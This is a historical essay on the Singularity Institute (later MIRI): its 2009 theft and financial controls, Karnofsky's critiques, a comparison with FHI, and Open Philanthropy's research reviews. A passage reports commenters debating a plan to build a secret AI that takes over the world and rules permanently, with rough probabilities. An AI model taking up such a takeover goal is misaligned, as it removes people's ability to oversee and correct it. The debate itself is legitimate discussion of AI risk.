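Commenters with some knowledge of the institute's affairs described how its financial oversight had changed by 2011. One wrote in the discussion of *SIAI Fundraising* that only the contractor had the relevant access before the theft, and that the controls on it had clearly been insufficient. The commenter believed that only the president and the chief operating officer could now use the accounts, while board members and some others could monitor them. Another comment, under the final essay, added that directors could view transactions online at any time and reviewed them at monthly meetings. The institute had also pressed criminal charges instead of bringing a civil suit, to deter others.

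These were real improvements, though monitoring mostly catches a theft after it has begun. Amy Willey, hired in December 2009, started the monthly board meetings in February 2010 but did not begin compiling monthly financial reports until December 2010, a year after the theft came to light.

Karnofsky was still dissatisfied in May 2012. In a much broader critique, he wrote that a theft so large relative to the budget shouldn't happen in such a small organisation, and called it "a major failure of hiring and/or internal controls". He had also seen no satisfactory public statement from the institute about what had happened and where the case stood, though he accepted that a statement might have to omit some details.

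Luke Muehlhauser, by then the executive director, replied in the comments. He conceded that the institute had not watched its funds closely enough to notice the theft in time. It had since consolidated its bank accounts, and three or four people regularly checked them. He also admitted that before September 2011 the institute had ignored its accountant's recommendations and had not followed best practice in bookkeeping, and said he was correcting this. So the controls that commenters had described in May 2011 were far from complete. Muehlhauser later said that having a few people watch the funds was one of several changes that had cost very little, which makes lack of money a weaker excuse for the earlier neglect.

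On the case itself, Muehlhauser wrote that the institute had won stipulated judgments for much of the money and had court dates coming up to seek the rest. A stipulated judgment is a court order whose terms both sides have agreed. It establishes that someone owes the money, not that they have paid it. (Muehlhauser dated the theft to 2010, but the 2009 return and Vassar's email show that this was a slip.)

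In a separate discussion, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, a reader asked whether the institute had got its money back. Another quoted Muehlhauser's comment and guessed that the criminal case had failed, but the comment doesn't mention the criminal charges. The institute's accounts on ProPublica for 2010 to 2012 have no entry that is clearly repaid money, although a charity could record a repayment under another heading.

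Some readers wanted stronger safeguards than extra people watching the accounts. One asked Muehlhauser whether two people should have to approve any large transfer, perhaps above $5,000 or $10,000, to make it harder for one person to steal. In July 2012 a commenter on Muehlhauser's full response, *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, described telling a friend who studied accounting about the theft. The friend immediately asked whether an outside accountant audited the institute's statements. They searched and found no sign of an audit, and the friend said he would never give to a charity without one. MIRI now publishes independently audited accounts, most recently its *Independent Auditors Report for 2025*.

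## The dispute over research output and accountability

Several commenters on *SIAI* wanted to know whether the institute's research was any good, which sound financial accounts couldn't show. GiveWell had asked the institute the same question in its February interview.

### "Hold" or "sell"

In his notes on the interview, GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky put the institute's spending at about $500,000 a year. More than a third of that went to the Visiting Fellows Program, which cost about $15,000 a month, although the staff said it had almost paid for itself in donations. Some plans had little to do with AI. Michael Vassar wanted to start a "Persistent Problems Group", in which recognised experts would make sense of confusing research on subjects such as diet. The institute hoped this would show outsiders how competent it was, but one of Reinhart's readers couldn't see how it related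 to existential risk.

Because the institute had no immediate plans for more money, Karnofsky saw no reason to send it new donors. He wondered whether to call it a "hold", meaning that only current donors should give, or a "sell", meaning that nobody should.

He already agreed that AI with the wrong goals could destroy humanity and that Friendly AI would be enormously valuable, but he doubted that these particular people could create it. He saw few impressive achievements, by which he meant successes at things many people had tried and few had managed. The institute had no patents or successful products, and its publications were in philosophy, whose relevance he questioned.

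The staff pointed to their supporters, especially Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had spent several days in the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, and became a donor when he couldn't find one. The staff also said they had often changed direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, had abandoned Flare, a new programming language, because he decided it was the wrong problem. Karnofsky found this understandable but said he would wait for the achievements. He left the interview without choosing between "hold" and "sell".

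The institute had another reason for having no patents or products. It wanted someone to build Friendly AI before anyone built an unfriendly one, and publishing techniques that were useful for general AI might help people building the unfriendly kind. Karnofsky replied that a group with unique insights should be able to profit from them in harmless areas such as speech recognition and translation. Translation now looks less harmless, because in 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, as a better way to translate text. But Karnofsky was right about the problem for donors, who could not tell whether such a group was keeping dangerous results secret or had none.

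### The objection to the plan itself

One commenter on Reinhart's essay thought the secrecy was itself dangerous. As the commenter understood the plan, the institute would build an AI that took over the world and hide its methods from anyone who might spot a mistake. The commenter called this "Horrendously, terrifyingly, irrationally wrong", and was less worried about an AI built by ordinary, careful engineers than about a Friendly AI that worked as intended, ruled forever and turned out worse than its makers had hoped. If that is right, good management makes the institute more dangerous, and donors should want it to fail.

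Another commenter answered with rough probabilities:

- the institute's AI would have an 80% chance of being unfriendly;
- anyone else's would have a chance above 99%;
- the institute had a 10% chance of finishing first if it worked in secret;
- it had less than a 1% chance if it published all its designs.

If we treat the limits as exact figures, secrecy gives a 2.9% chance that the first such AI is friendly, and openness gives about 1.2%. However, the commenter assumed that publishing would not make other people's AI safer. If it raised their chance of success from 1% to 3%, openness would give a slightly better chance than secrecy. Nobody in the thread had evidence for either figure, and the commenter later said the numbers were "exaggerated for effect".

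The calculation also assumes that a friendly AI would be good. The critic disputed this, fearing that such an AI would impose one set of human values on the universe forever. The commenter replied that the 80% already included any AI that took over and then went wrong in unpredictable ways. This answers the objection only for people who think an AI with permanent control could count as a success.

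A third participant suggested, as a compromise, that the institute publicly discuss what an AI should value but keep quiet about how to make one powerful. This would have given donors something to judge. An earlier commenter had said that nobody could separate the two.

### The comparison with Oxford

In *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* (September 2011), LessWrong member Kaj Sotala compared the Singularity Institute's output with that of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Nick Bostrom's research group at Oxford, to decide which made better use of donations. Sotala took FHI's figures from its achievement report. The Singularity Institute had no such report, so its figures came mostly from its blog.

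| | FHI | Singularity Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 22 highlighted journal articles | 15 papers |
| Citations to them | 59 | 1 |
| Other writing | 34 book chapters; a report on brain emulation with 15 citations | The Sequences, about a million words |
| Talks | 95 | Not counted, but far fewer |
| Funding | About $711,000 (October 2008 to September 2009) | $426,000 (2008); $628,000 (2009) |

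FHI had somewhat more money, but not nearly enough to explain the gap. A commenter estimated FHI's budget by doubling its total donations, which FHI had described as about half its budget. The two organizations also had similar numbers of staff for a while. For this point, Sotala used Reinhart's essay, which had found that the Singularity Institute paid salaries to three people in both 2008 and 2009.

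The citations are weaker evidence than they appear. Sotala warned that Google Scholar counts authors citing themselves, and that papers from 2010 had hardly had time to be cited. One FHI article, on drugs and other methods of improving human thinking, accounted for 39 of the 59 citations, and a draft had been online since 2006. The next most cited, on estimating the risk of unlikely disasters, had five. So almost nobody was citing either group on the subject that mattered most to the institute's donors. Some of FHI's staff worked on unrelated subjects; one, for example, had written about John Locke's answer to a puzzle about blindness.

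Sotala thought the Sequences might have had more influence than all the papers from both groups, though this would be very hard to measure. He still found FHI's record "a lot more impressive overall" and thought FHI might be the better place for his money. He added that FHI was less focused on AI, and that Yudkowsky had stopped writing the Sequences, possibly the Singularity Institute's biggest achievement.

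Luke Muehlhauser, who had just joined the institute as a research fellow, replied that the two groups were complementary. FHI had Oxford's name and could publish academic books and papers. The Singularity Institute was free to do odd things that drew people in, such as LessWrong, the Summit and Yudkowsky's novel-length fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Muehlhauser called the novel the most reviewed fan fiction on its website, but readers soon found *Twilight* stories with more reviews.

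The reply is a good argument for having both organisations, but it doesn't help a donor choose between them. Muehlhauser himself praised FHI's "rather incredible productivity". Bostrom later gave the more practical advice to support whichever one was about to go under.

### Karnofsky's verdict in 2012

Fifteen months after the interview, Karnofsky published a long critique. He had read most of the Sequences and talked to many of the institute's supporters. His view was now close to a "sell", in the terms he had used in 2011. He thought donors would probably do more for the institute's mission by withholding their money, although he accepted that it should have some funding.

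Karnofsky also objected to the institute's plan to design a Friendly AI. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument that the design was safe, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He thought it safer to build AI as a tool, which works out an answer and shows it to a person, as Google Maps does with a route, than as an agent, which acts on the answer itself.

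Karnofsky saw the same lack of testing in how the institute ran itself. A charity can continue for years without making anything useful if its donors are happy, whereas a business would lose its customers. He wanted the institute to create feedback loops, meaning regular signals from outside about whether its work was succeeding. It could seek endorsements from people who were hard to convince, or invent something that others would pay for. He thought its supporters instead took the Sequences as proof of unusual rationality. He had enjoyed them, but he wrote that they didn't show their author was unusually rational, just as good essays about basketball don't show that their author can play.

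He also found that the institute produced few publications per person. The core staff seemed to spend more time on LessWrong posts and rationality training than on the theory of Friendly AI, and Yudkowsky was writing books for the general public. Karnofsky welcomed the strategic plan and monthly updates that the institute had begun to publish. But its goals were either basic, such as designing a new website, or vague, such as publishing more papers, so a donor couldn't use them to tell whether the institute had failed.

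Commenters on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique* disagreed about whether any of this was new. One thought the missing money and the publication record should already have made it obvious that the institute was a bad investment. Another had often heard the opposite on LessWrong and found Karnofsky very persuasive.

### Concessions and reforms

Muehlhauser, who had become executive director in November 2011, had read a draft of the critique and agreed with much of its criticism of management. In a comment he listed what had changed since September 2011. The institute now had a strategic plan, a working donor database and a list of the research problems it was trying to solve. Staff logged their work, and he met regularly with each of them. He expected more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all previous years combined, and had hired a philosopher, Rachael Briggs, to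 explain Yudkowsky's decision theory in a form that academics could follow. He said the list showed only that the institute was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function".

Yudkowsky added that none of this could have happened without more funding than in earlier years. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, writing that the list of research problems had taken him only 16 hours. Several other changes came directly from *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*. When he telephoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He blamed "a gap in general rationality", although the institute taught rationality.

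He wrote that when he arrived as an intern in April 2011, he felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate, because "I could see it from the inside and it wasn't pretty." Reinhart posted his first draft that month. The tax returns had looked reassuring to an outsider at a time when he, and by his account others inside the institute, had doubts about asking for money.

Yudkowsky then clarified that he had known he couldn't run the organisation, and that the people he had hoped would run it hadn't succeeded either. He said donations had kept it alive long enough to find Muehlhauser, and had let it risk keeping him on before anyone knew he would become director. This is plausible, and it is a reason not to withhold money from a weak charity. But many badly run charities never find a good manager, and donors can't tell in advance which ones will. Better advice might not have been enough, since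 a commenter reported that Yudkowsky had read the *Dummies* book in 2000, when he was founding the institute.

Muehlhauser answered in full in July 2012 with *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*. He admitted that the institute's arguments were often vague, that it had not tried very hard to get impressive endorsements, and that its leaders had often been "pretty irrational about organizational development". He conceded nothing to the criticism that its plan was dangerous. He argued that any powerful AI, whether a tool or an agent, would need experts who could foresee the consequences of its design. Even if the first six teams built only tools, he added, a seventh might build an agent because agents are more powerful. He was right about the incentive, as AI companies now compete to build agents.

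He said the institute lacked research because it had needed to build a movement first. A Friendly AI team would cost at least a few million dollars a year and require exceptional mathematicians, so the institute had spent its time finding donors and recruits through LessWrong and the Summit. This explains the activities Karnofsky had complained about, but it also means donors had been paying mostly for preparation.

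His answer on feedback was less convincing. He said commercial products would distract from the institute's main work, and that nobody gets quick feedback on forecasts 30 years ahead. But he acknowledged that FHI did the same kind of forecasting and had still published peer-reviewed papers and won major awards.

### What reviewers later made of the research

The institute turned to full-time technical research in 2013, when it became MIRI. In 2016, its work received the outside review that donors had lacked. Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky was by then executive director, asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed them, and an Open Philanthropy staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

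Most of the reviewers thought the work was difficult but unimpressive, though they rated one paper on computer-checked proofs more highly. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers also agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning has driven AI's progress since then, so this criticism has become the most damaging part of the review.

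The comparison with a student was a little unfair, because Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they would have too little time to discuss the work. If so, their opinion is weak evidence against MIRI, but it is also hard to see what evidence could have reassured a donor.

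Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 after deciding against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. It credited MIRI with describing the problem of giving AI the right values in depth as early as 2001, when few others paid attention, and with helping other researchers and organisations get started. Muehlhauser had claimed these kinds of benefit in 2011, and a citation count would not have included either.

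*Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* announced a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy made the grant largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had praised MIRI's work on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical on balance after considering its advisers' views. It then gave $2,652,500 (Open Philanthropy, 2019) and another $7,703,750 in 2020, which brought its four grants to about $14.6 million. It saw the pros and cons much as before and let a committee set the amounts, so the increases don't show that it had become more impressed by the research.

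By then outsiders had less research to review. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", making the caution it had expressed to GiveWell in 2011 a general policy. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) told supporters that research had "continued apace" and detailed hiring, fundraising and spending. Donors could check those details but had to trust MIRI about any results it withheld.

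The secret research didn't lead to the breakthrough that might have justified it. MIRI reconsidered its strategy in 2021 and 2022 and scaled back its plans for research, according to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024). Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had led MIRI since 2015, came to feel that their past efforts had failed. They judged those efforts more harshly than Open Philanthropy had, but they deserve credit for changing course.

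### From research to public warnings

MIRI now mainly tries to persuade the public and governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The change was gradual, and in November 2023 MIRI's chief executive still described it to a US Senate forum as an organisation that studied technical challenges (Bourgon 2023, *Written statement*). A reader of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) welcomed the new direction but wondered whether staff hired for their technical skill could do such different work. Another reader, commenting on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), asked what would happen to the theorists, and someone replied that MIRI still sponsored some research on making AI safe.

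In autumn 2026 MIRI was publishing policy memos, including one on Chinese statements about AI governance, and news analysis under the name AI StopWatch. It was also giving away 1,000 electronic copies of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This output is easy to count, but its influence on governments is about as hard to judge as the old research.

Donors have continued to look into such organisations themselves. After Reinhart's essay, readers asked for a similar study of the companies that freeze people after death in the hope of reviving them, and Reinhart was willing to write one later. A LessWrong post on the finances of one of these companies, Alcor, appeared in July 2011, and in September gwern read the filings of the Edge Foundation, which runs Edge.org. A 2018 guide for individual donors to AI safety linked to Reinhart's essay.

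MIRI now tells donors more about its fundraising than it did in 2011. Its report on the December 2025 appeal shows that 155 returning donors gave 62% of the money and 195 new donors gave the rest. MIRI also reports that $582,427 arrived on the last day. Readers can learn little from these figures about what the money achieved.

During the appeal, some readers asked for more concrete evidence of results. A MIRI employee replied that the organization wanted the freedom to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of working, "without exhaustive justification of each one". The employee cited the earlier research papers, the book and the governance team's work as examples of what donations had paid for, but said that MIRI was not really asking for money from people who wanted a short, clear chain from their gift to its effect.
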